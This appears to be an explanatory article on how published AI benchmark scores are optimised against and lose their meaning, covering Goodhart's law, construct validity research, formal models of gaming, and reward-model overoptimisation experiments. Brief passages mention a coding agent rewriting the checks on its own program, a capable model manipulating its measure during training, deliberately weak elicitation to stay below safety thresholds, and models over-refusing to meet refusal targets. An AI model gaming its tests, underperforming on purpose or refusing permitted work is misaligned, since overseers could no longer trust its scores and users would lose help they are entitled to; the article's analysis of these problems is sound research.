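# How published AI benchmark targets are optimised against and change meaning over time

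## What a benchmark target is and how its number can lose its meaning

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks might be exam questions, bugs in real software, or dangerous requests that a model should refuse. The scoring rule turns the model's answers into a number, usually a percentage. A benchmark target is a published score that a developer has reason to reach because customers, managers or regulators expect or reward it. People who have never seen the tasks then act on the number, for instance by buying a model or approving it for release.

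A benchmark target's meaning can change while its number stays the same. Developers may focus on raising the score and neglect the ability it is meant to measure. Testing methods may also change, until a model that scores 60% is a different kind of model from one that scored 60% when the target was new.

### How a benchmark produces a score

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates it into an ability of interest (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to the problems) and a metric (exact match with the stored answer). The ability or tendency that a benchmark's makers want to measure is called the construct. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the share of correct answers serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct.

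GSM8K needs only one answer to each question. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, and running these tests takes more machinery. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the usual terms. A single test is a task, or item, and each attempt at it is a trial. The scaffold is the software around the model, which passes on the instructions, carries out the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. A grader then scores the outcome. For a flight-booking task, the grader looks for a reservation in the database, since a model's output can report a booking that does not exist. The grader can be a short program, another model or a person. Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they reject valid answers written in a form the programmer did not foresee.

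Each of these parts affects the number. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials passes about 98% of the time if the rule requires at least one success in three trials, but only about 42% of the time if it requires three. Extra attempts also use more test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer rather than to train the model. Graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

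Anthropic concludes that a test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together, so a score means little without a record of the set-up. Guidance on set-ups is still scattered. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI testing bodies, excludes agent tests, noting that they raise further questions about scaffold design and the configuration of the test environment.

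### How a score becomes a target

Leaderboards rank models in public, and a high place attracts customers and press. Developers launch models with tables of benchmark scores, which the next developer tries to beat. Inside a company, a benchmark may be a goal from its first day. Anthropic advises starting tests of new abilities with a low pass rate, to give teams "a hill to climb", and lists metrics for researchers to optimise against among the benefits of testing. In a developer conference talk, *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets*, Ryhl (2026) presented ways to design tests that a coding agent can optimise against without a researcher.

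Governments have also begun to rely on benchmarks. The EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) note in a web summary of their research. In the United States, the national standards institute, NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument in its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and expects sound testing to inform decisions about which AI systems to buy. Several AI companies also publish safety frameworks that commit them to safeguards based on what their models can do, and benchmark scores form part of the evidence.

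Rules of this sort use scores in two ways. An acceptance threshold is a score that a model must meet before its developer may release it. A trigger threshold is a score, or another quantity such as the computation used in training, that brings extra duties or safeguards once a model reaches it.

When a benchmark has an acceptance threshold, the developer gains from a high score and so has a reason to train towards the test. Suppose a model must refuse 95% of the dangerous requests in a fixed set. The easiest way to comply may be to make the model refuse more of everything. Consistent with this worry, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that models that scored well on refusing dangerous requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal, where the right response is to help. A threshold on refusal alone would therefore tend to favour models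 that also refuse requests they should help with, though the correlation does not show that any developer was training towards one.

A trigger threshold, a score above which safeguards are required, gives developers a reason to prefer a low score, because safeguards cost money and cause delays. A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model few attempts and a crude scaffold and stopping testing once the result falls below the threshold. Testers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance elicitation. Without knowing how much elicitation took place, an outsider cannot tell whether a model is unable to do the tasks or was not tested hard enough. Keeping the test items secret makes it harder to train a model towards an acceptance threshold, a score it must reach, but does not prevent weak elicitation under a trigger threshold.

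### Optimisation and drift

Optimising against the number is the more familiar way for a target to go wrong. For example, a company might promise a score of 90% on a fixed set of 500 medical exam questions when its current model scores 78%. The team writes thousands of practice questions in the same style, trains twenty versions of the model on them and keeps the version with the best score, 91%. Doctors then write 500 fresh questions of equal difficulty, on which the old model again scores 78% and the new one 82%. Judging by the fresh questions, the model's medical ability has risen by 4 points, while its published score has risen by 13. The other 9 points are score inflation, the part of a rise in score that is not matched by a rise in the construct.

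Nobody in this example copied a test question. The gap could have been even wider if the training data had contained the questions or their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues argue that something close to contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Researchers who repeatedly try to improve on a popular benchmark keep the methods that happen to suit it, and over time those methods fit the benchmark better than the ability it is meant to measure.

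A target's meaning can drift even when nobody is optimising for the score. Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 40% of a set of computer-security puzzles. Its experts chose 40% after testing models with one attempt per puzzle and no tools. In those tests, only models that could help a novice break into a small firm's network reached 40%. Two years later, testers routinely supply a command line and allow fifty attempts. A model that scored 25% under the old conditions now scores 55%, although nobody has retrained it. The model may have been dangerous all along, since real attackers have tools too, or fifty attempts may let even a weak model stumble on the answers. Either way, 40% no longer means what the experts chose it to mean.

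The government could have published its threshold with declared assumptions, the conditions under which the number was meant to hold (one attempt and no tools). It could also run a dozen models under both set-ups to find which new score corresponds to the old 40%, a procedure called linking.

Some drift in a benchmark's meaning is deliberate and harmless. Anthropic describes teams that keep running a test after their agent has started to score highly on it, to check that the agent hasn't got worse. The teams know that the same tasks used to measure whether the agent could do a job at all and now measure whether it still does the job reliably.

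Optimisation and drift can look the same from outside because both can raise scores. Fresh test items help reveal optimisation, and rerunning old models under the new conditions helps reveal drift.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People who write about measures that have lost their meaning usually cite Goodhart's law, often in words that Goodhart did not write. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he wrote the paper behind the law for a 1975 conference in Sydney. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), later reprinted in a book of his essays, examines Britain's troubled experience with a new system of monetary control. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He had in mind the link between the quantity of money and national income, on which central banks had begun to rely.

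A measure can lose its meaning without anyone cheating. In his 1997 memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart attributes much of the British breakdown to a rule change that encouraged banks to compete for deposits. He also calls the law a "jocular footnote". A later first-person account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), says the remark rested on limited empirical observation, not deeper analysis. It adds that authorities want to be seen to meet the targets they set, and may overlook manipulation so they can claim success. Most retellings omit this point, but a regulator or safety team that has published a benchmark threshold may be tempted to do the same.

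Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, formulated a similar law at about the same time. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law doesn't cover this second effect, the damage to the process being measured. One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Under pressure to raise it, police and prosecutors gave lighter sentences to burglars who confessed to additional unsolved burglaries, which made the statistic less accurate and also made justice worse.

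The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, and the Cambridge scientist McIntyre (2000) observes that her restatement is shorter and more general than the original. It is also more absolute, since Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree. Taken alone, Strathern's sentence leaves no room for a target that damages its measure only a little. Her own example is milder. The more universities come to expect an upper second-class degree, the less it distinguishes between students. Benchmarks on which nearly every model scores highly likewise do little to distinguish between models.

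Goodhart's wording is the most useful of the three for AI benchmarks because it identifies the relationship between score and ability as the thing that breaks. Among past models, a certain score went with a certain level of ability. Anyone who sets a threshold relies on that relationship holding for future models, whose developers know about the threshold. Campbell's wording also warns that training itself may suffer, as with the model that refuses everything. None of the three quite covers drift that would have happened even if nobody had cared about the score, although Goodhart's banks come close, since they were responding to new rules and had no target to beat.

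### Construct validity

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern all began with measures that had once worked, but many AI benchmarks have never been shown to work. The question is one of construct validity, a term from psychology that Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest, or construct. Evidence of validity includes tasks that cover the important parts of the construct, scores that predict performance in real settings, and scores that agree more with other tests of the same construct than with tests of different ones.

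To see how benchmark makers handle this, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about every benchmark.

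Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Data from earlier benchmarks was reused in 42.6%, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Both practices raise the risk of contamination and can build in peculiarities of the source. For example, a maths exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it is weak evidence that a model can do harder sums. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so a developer can beat a rival's published score by a margin that chance alone would explain.

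These figures describe academic practice better than they describe the whole field, because the review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Some of the coding also required judgement. When two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but hardly uncertain enough to make the overall picture a good one.

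Desai and colleagues studied validity by testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks. After excluding 8 benchmarks with saturated or unreliable scores, they checked whether benchmarks with the same stated subject ranked the models alike. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge did, though reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. For safety subjects such as bias and refusal, agreement was often weak and sometimes near zero or negative. The researchers caution that safety concepts may have many separate dimensions, in which case weak agreement need not mean the tests are bad. Even so, meeting a "safety" target on one of these benchmarks may indicate little about how a model would score on another.

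One of their cases is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. A developer that had promised a certain BBQ score could therefore reach it by improving the model's reasoning without reducing its bias, even if it never trained the model towards the test.

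## Theory of why pressure on a measure weakens it

A score can stop tracking an ability in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal directly and so accepts whatever scores above some cut-off on a proxy. Under regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Under extremal Goodhart, selection reaches scores so unusual that the usual relationship between score and goal breaks down. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party, with its own aims, exploits the regulator's reliance on the score.

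### Luck in high scores

Regressional Goodhart can occur without strategic behaviour. A model's score is the sum of its true ability and error from the particular items on the test, ambiguous wording and randomness in the model's answers. A very high score probably reflects both high ability and favourable error, so it tends to overstate the model's ability, even if the test is unbiased across models as a whole.

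Suppose ability has a variance of 16 across a population of models, test error has a variance of 9, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Scores then have a variance of 25, of which ability accounts for 16/25, or 0.64. Multiplying a model's lead in score by this fraction gives its expected lead in ability. A model that scores 10 points above the mean therefore has an expected ability 6.4 points above it, and an expected test error of 3.6 points. Among models with that score, ability varies around the estimate with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

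Testing many versions and keeping the best increases the amount by which luck inflates the score. If a company trains twenty versions of equal ability, and the test error is as above, the best score will exceed their true level by 5.6 points on average.

Errors may also depend on ability. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the general fraction for normal distributions, (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of ability, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between them. If more capable models are also better at exploiting flaws in the questions, c is positive. With c = 3 in the example above, the fraction falls from 0.64 to 0.61.

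Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable because every inexact measure has it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest of the four to overcome because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both are right, since multiplying each lead by 0.64 removes the average overstatement but can't show which models were lucky. It also leaves the ranking unchanged when every model took the same test. The correction requires an estimate of the error variance, and most benchmark papers compare models without any estimate of uncertainty.

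### Luck at a threshold

At an acceptance threshold, luck can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a model must fail on fewer than 5% of a set of safety items, and its true failure rate is 5.5%. On 1,000 fresh items it will fail 55 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. It has a chance of about 22% of failing fewer than 50 times and passing. If the developer may try five times, with 1,000 new items each time, the chance of at least one pass is about 72%. (If exactly 50 failures also count as a pass, the figures are 27% and 79%.)

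A regulator who knows that there will be five attempts can allow for them. Lowering the limit to 38 failures per attempt cuts the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 5.5% passes at least once in five attempts to about 4%. But a safer model, with a true failure rate of 4.5%, would then pass each attempt only about one time in six. A longer test avoids much of this problem. With 10,000 items and the original 5% limit, the model with the 5.5% failure rate has about a 1% chance of passing a single attempt and about a 6% chance of passing at least once in five.

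These calculations hold only if every attempt uses fresh items. If the developer resubmits an unchanged model on the same 1,000 items, and the model answers consistently, the result will be the same each time and the chance of a pass stays near 22%. If the developer instead studies the results and adjusts the model between attempts, the chance can climb well above 72%, because the adjustments can fix the model's behaviour on those items while leaving its failure rate on all other requests at 5.5%.

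Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse this problem in *The Ladder* for machine learning competitions, in which teams submit answers repeatedly and see their score each time. The usual statistical guarantees assume that the models were chosen independently of the test items, and that assumption fails once earlier scores influence later submissions. In an extreme case, a competitor can raise their score using only earlier scores. They submit a hundred sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse every sheet that scored below half, and then answer each question by majority vote of the hundred sheets. The final answers will score about 60% on that test and 50% on any other.

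Blum and Hardt show that the worst-case error on an ordinary leaderboard, which a determined competitor could cause, grows with the square root of the number of submissions. They propose publishing a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, which slows the growth to a power of the logarithm. However, many competitors don't try to exploit the leaderboard. When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition under their rule, the leaderboard hardly changed because the original teams had done little overfitting.

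### Scores outside the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart can occur on a test with no random error. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. Its readings may predict storm damage well on ordinary days but badly in a hurricane.

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make very high scores a worse measure of ability. Suppose 4% of the answers in the key are wrong. Among models that score between 50% and 80%, a higher score is good evidence of higher ability. But a model that answered every question correctly would score 96% and miss a target of 98%. A model that scores 99% must have reproduced some of the mistakes, most likely because its training data contained the key, so above 96% a higher score is evidence of contamination.

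The relationship can also fail without any such break. People who study a narrow range of weak models may fit a straight line to a curve, and the error may show only when stronger models arrive. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data, and notes that a sharp change of behaviour at the extremes is harder to anticipate than regressional error. The Bayesian correction for luck does not help here, because it assumes that the relationship seen among past models still holds.

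### Raising the score directly

The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only that someone select models by score, whereas causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes to change the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training models against an imperfect automatic grader, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length predicts quality. If a developer trains a model to write longer answers, a grader that has learned to favour length will give them higher marks even when they are no more informative.

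Manheim and Garrabrant separate several cases by where the intervention occurs. In the crudest case, someone changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. A coding agent that rewrites the automatic checks on its own program does much the same. Someone can also intervene on a step between the ability and the score, for instance by training a model to format its answers the way a strict grading program requires. If the grader had been rejecting correct answers, the new score may be more accurate than the old one.

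A third possibility is to act on a common cause of the score and the goal. Their example is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Marks on two tests may both rise, but each mark becomes a weaker predictor of the other, because the skill that had linked them now varies less from pupil to pupil. The pupils may be no worse off, so a weaker correlation is not proof of harm.

### Developers who respond to the rule

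In the best-known story of adversarial Goodhart, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a government bought only from developers above a certain benchmark score, a developer could respond by commissioning thousands of near-copies of the test questions. The party gaming the measure may also be one the target was never aimed at. If developers choose training data by its effect on a benchmark, a company that sells data can add near-copies of the test questions to make its product look effective.

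A sufficiently capable model could itself manipulate the measure during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warns that the patterns it measured may not hold for stronger ones.

Economists have a more general account of why people's responses make forecasts wrong, known as the Lucas critique. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised estimating a relationship from past data and using it to predict the effects of a new policy. The past relationship reflects decisions that people made under the old policy. When the policy changes, their best decisions change too, and so does the relationship.

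His central example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, a firm that sees the price of its own product rise cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising or only its own, so it produces somewhat more. Suppose output goes 0.5% above trend for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what firms expected. If inflation averages 2% and firms expect 2%, a year of 4% inflation will bring output 1% above trend, and an economist who looks at the data will find a stable trade-off. If a government then runs inflation at 4% permanently, firms will come to expect 4% and output will return to trend. The measurements were accurate, but the trade-off existed only while inflation differed from what firms expected.

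A score threshold relies on the same kind of relationship, here between score and ability. Even a strong correlation among past models does not show that the relationship will hold once the threshold is set, because those models' developers faced different incentives.

Lucas thought economists still had some chance of predicting how people would respond to a policy if the government announced its rule and people understood it. They could not predict the response to unannounced changes that followed no pattern. This is an argument for evaluators to publish the rules by which they will test models and act on the results.

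### Effort on what is not measured

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do damage if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher who could receive a bonus for pupils' results on a test that covers basic skills but not higher-order thinking. The bonus encourages the teacher to work harder, but also to move time from untested skills to tested ones.

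When the test has no random error and the teacher devotes some effort to both, the best bonus for each unit of tested performance is

v₁ − v₂ × (c₁₂ / c₂₂).

Here v₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills, and v₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. The quantity c₁₂ measures how much the teacher's cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and c₂₂ measures how quickly the cost of further effort on higher-order thinking rises as the teacher does more of it.

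Say that v₁ is 10 and v₂ is 8. If teaching one skill made the other neither harder nor easier to teach, c₁₂ would be zero and the best bonus would be 10. If the two compete for the teacher's time and c₁₂/c₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus falls to 6. At a ratio of 1.25 it falls to zero, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the ratio is negative, and at −0.5 the best bonus rises to 14. Random error in the test moves the best bonus towards zero, because a teacher who dislikes risk needs compensation for an uncertain income.

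Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract. In their example, a builder divides attention between finishing on time and working carefully. The homeowner can measure timeliness but not care, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's attention away from care. The benchmark equivalent of a fixed wage is to publish scores and attach no consequences to them. However, the proof assumes a worker willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus. An AI developer would need some other reason, such as its reputation with customers, to work on qualities that nobody measures.

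Their model also suggests reorganising the work. Since the harm comes from people moving effort between tasks, an employer can give the measured tasks to one person and the unmeasured ones to another. An AI company could similarly give honesty work its own team and budget, which the people responsible for coding scores cannot draw on.

*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) notes that much of the later theory assumes every response to a scoring rule is gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan drop that assumption and ask when a rule can encourage real improvement. In their classroom example, a student can cheat in the exam, copy homework from the internet, or study, which raises both the exam and homework marks.

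Suppose an hour of study adds 6 marks to both the exam and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 10 to the exam, and an hour of copying adds 10 to the homework. If the exam and the homework each count for half the grade, an hour of study adds 6 marks to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 5, so a student who cares only about the grade will study. If the exam counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 8, so the student will cheat. If study adds only 4 marks to each piece of work, the student can get the same marks from 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, which is quicker than an hour of study, and no choice of weights will make studying the fastest way to raise the grade.

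Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result. A rule that rewards higher marks can induce the desired effort only if the student can't get the same marks with less effort by undesired means. If any such rule works, a simple weighted sum works too. For benchmarks, this favours combining tests whose scores would rise together after a real improvement but not after a trick. For example, a target that combined a test of refusing dangerous requests with a test of over-refusal would give the developer more reason to teach the model to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

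### A game between an evaluator and a developer

No weighting can help with an ability for which the evaluator has no test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether an evaluator can still give a developer a reason to work on it. They model the problem as a game. Let F be the set of all tasks that matter to society, and |F| the number of tasks in it. Each task f has a weight μ(f), its share of real-world importance, and the weights add up to 1. The social value of a model is its weighted average score over F. The evaluator has tests for only some of the tasks in F.

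In this game, the evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds the model it expects to score best. Finally, the evaluator tests the model on the chosen tasks and publishes the result.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer knows exactly which tasks will count towards the score and gains nothing by improving performance on any others. The researchers prove that for any fixed list drawn from an incomplete collection, there is some set of missing tasks, with some weights, for which the developer's choice is not the best for society. This does not mean that a fixed list always fails, because society may lose little if the training that improves the listed tasks also improves the missing ones.

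Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its collection of tasks private and draws one at random. Let π(f) be the probability that the developer assigns to task f being drawn. The developer's best choice is the model with the highest average score when each task is weighted by π(f). A task affects that choice if the developer thinks it might be drawn, even if the evaluator has no test for it. So the evaluator can benefit when the developer overestimates how much the evaluator can test.

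How well this works depends on how close the developer's guess is to society's weights. The loss is the social value of the best possible model minus that of the model the developer builds. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 4B·TV, where B is the largest gap that any two models can have on a single task and TV is the total variation distance between μ and π. This distance is half the sum, over all tasks f, of the absolute difference between μ(f) and π(f). It is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and 1 when they have no task in common.

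In a hypothetical example, coding, medicine and honesty are equally important tasks, but the evaluator has tests only for coding and medicine. If it publishes them, the developer's weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and TV is 1/3. If it keeps them private and the developer guesses 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, TV falls to about 0.13. The bound on the loss falls from 1.33B to 0.53B. The 1.33B bound is uninformative, however, because the loss is a weighted average of gaps on single tasks, none of which exceeds B, so the loss can't exceed B.

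A shorter argument gives a bound half as large. The loss is the socially best model's average lead over the developer's model across tasks, using society's weights. The same average using the developer's weights cannot be positive, because the developer chose the model that does best under those weights. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the two averages, which is at most 2B·TV. In the example, the bound is 0.67B for the published test and 0.27B for the private one.

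Secrecy tends to become less effective over time. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that it is a robust defence against gaming, because people can learn about a hidden rule from the decisions it produces. Truong and colleagues include this in their model by letting the evaluator run a test in every round and reveal the tasks afterwards. Let m be the number of tasks the developer has seen so far. The developer starts with society's weights as its guess and updates towards the frequencies it observes. After m tasks, the observed frequencies make up m/(m + |F|) of its new guess. TV is at most that fraction, so the loss is at most 4Bm/(m + |F|).

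This bound soon becomes uninformative too. It reaches B, the largest possible loss, when 4m equals m + |F|, which is when m equals |F|/3. With 400 tasks in F and 10 revealed in each round, this happens in the fourteenth round. The tighter version, 2Bm/(m + |F|), remains informative until m reaches |F|, after forty rounds.

Both versions assume that the developer's initial guess carries as much weight as |F| observations. The published theorem gives it the weight of a single observation, but the proof uses |F|. With a weight of one, neither version would be informative after even one task. The bounds are also upper limits, not forecasts. If the evaluator's collection matches society's needs, a developer who learns everything about it learns the right weights. Leakage does harm when the collection is skewed, because the developer learns what it can safely neglect.

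An evaluator could slow the leak by using fewer tasks in each round, but the scores would be noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have variance σ², their average over k tasks drawn from a large collection has a variance of about σ²/k. Truong and colleagues suggest a formula for the best k, which depends on how quickly the evaluator corrects the gaps in the collection. With 400 tasks, a correction of 10% per round and a σ of 0.3, the formula gives k = 2, which is too few to rank models on a leaderboard. The formula gives variance and social loss equal weight, but people who use scores to compare models would probably give variance more.

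Correcting the gaps is the more promising remedy. In a simulation with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never changed its mix of tasks, but rose and then fell when the evaluator kept adding what was missing. The simulated evaluator found gaps in proportion to their size, as if users reliably complained most about the worst failures. Real evaluators may take much longer to notice a missing ability.

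This use of secrecy fits Lucas's case for announced rules. The evaluator in the game publishes its scoring rule and its method of drawing tasks, and withholds only the task collection and the result of the draw. The developer can plan around the rule without knowing which tasks will count.

### When a target can keep working

A target can remain useful when effort to improve the measure also improves the construct. It may also remain useful under heavy selection if large errors are rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

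With normally distributed errors, very large ones almost never occur. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the expected value of the goal keeps rising. In the earlier example, with variances of 16 for ability and 9 for error, the correlation between score and ability is 0.8 across all models and about 0.41 among those that score more than 10 points above the mean. That top group's ability still averages 7.6 points above the mean. A leaderboard with such errors ranks its top models badly, but they are still much better than the rest.

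Errors with thick tails are more dangerous. Suppose one model in a hundred, regardless of ability, has memorised the test and gains 40 points, and the other errors are as before. A lead of 10 points still implies an expected lead of 6.4 points in ability. If the lead exceeds about 23 points, memorisation is the more likely explanation. A model that leads by 40 points has almost certainly memorised the test, so its expected ability is only average. In a large field, a model with a lead of 20 points would be a better choice than the highest scorer.

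El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between measure and goal can become negative among top scorers when errors follow a power law, which makes very large errors much more common than under a normal distribution. As a rough guide, they suggest that with an overall correlation of 0.9, one can safely be no more selective than choosing the top half or so. Choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. No benchmark is likely to come close to that, so if benchmark errors did follow a power law, the guide would rule out most uses of a leaderboard.

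The effect of selection depends on how errors relate to the goal as well as on the thickness of the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, as they would if weak developers were the most likely to cheat. Stricter selection then drives the goal towards its minimum. Among the power laws they consider, the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner, the opposite of what one would expect if errors were independent of the goal.

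Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that for general-purpose AI the harmful case is plausibly the default, because the conditions for a benign outcome are narrow and nobody has shown that real systems meet them. They add that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, and conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

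This argument has less force for a benchmark score than for open-ended training, because the theorems describe what happens as the measure rises without limit, and a benchmark score stops at 100%. Assuming thin tails is reasonable when the error is the sum of many small accidents, as with fresh items and a sound answer key, but not when a single event, such as a leaked answer key, can add 40 points. An evaluator can't tell from past scores alone which situation will come next. Keeping fresh items in reserve doesn't let the evaluator predict the point at which higher scores stop reflecting greater ability, but it does let them find out fairly quickly that a model has passed it.

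## Experiments that train or test models against a measure

Researchers need a second measure that nobody has optimised against to find out when a rising score has stopped reflecting rising ability. Outside the laboratory, there often isn't one. Several groups have built one into an experiment, either as a stand-in for the ground truth or as a new version of an old test.

### Training against an imperfect grader

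Companies train chat models partly with reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then predicts which answers people would prefer. Its predictions are a proxy for human judgement, and checking them against real people throughout training would be expensive. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore used a large reward model in place of people and called its output the gold score. This gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of the labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

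The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to produce answers with high proxy scores. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the answers from their starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9.

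With d as the square root of KL, the gold score R followed two formulas:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In both formulas, α represents the early gains and β the growing damage from the proxy's errors. As d grows, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). It has lost all its gains at twice the peak distance under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance under the second.

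Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3, with the gold score measured in standard deviations from its starting level. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 43 raises the gold score by 0.83, which is the peak. Picking from 1,000 answers raises it by only 0.66, and picking from 60,000 by 0.16. Someone who saw only the proxy score would think that picking from 60,000 worked best.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score started to fall later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter language model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the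 same KL. A penalty on KL, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Normally distributed random error in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it would make the gold score lag behind the proxy score but never drop. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from.

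They also used the reinforcement-learning formula to estimate how much replacing the proxy during training would help. If developers retrain it on fresh labels at k evenly spaced points, the final gold score rises by βd log k. Each doubling of k therefore adds the same amount to the score but requires twice as many labels. The researchers didn't test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same from one proxy to the next.

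Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than it supports the exact equations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted its results well, but so did a quadratic curve in d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use them to work out how many more labels would delay the peak by a given amount.

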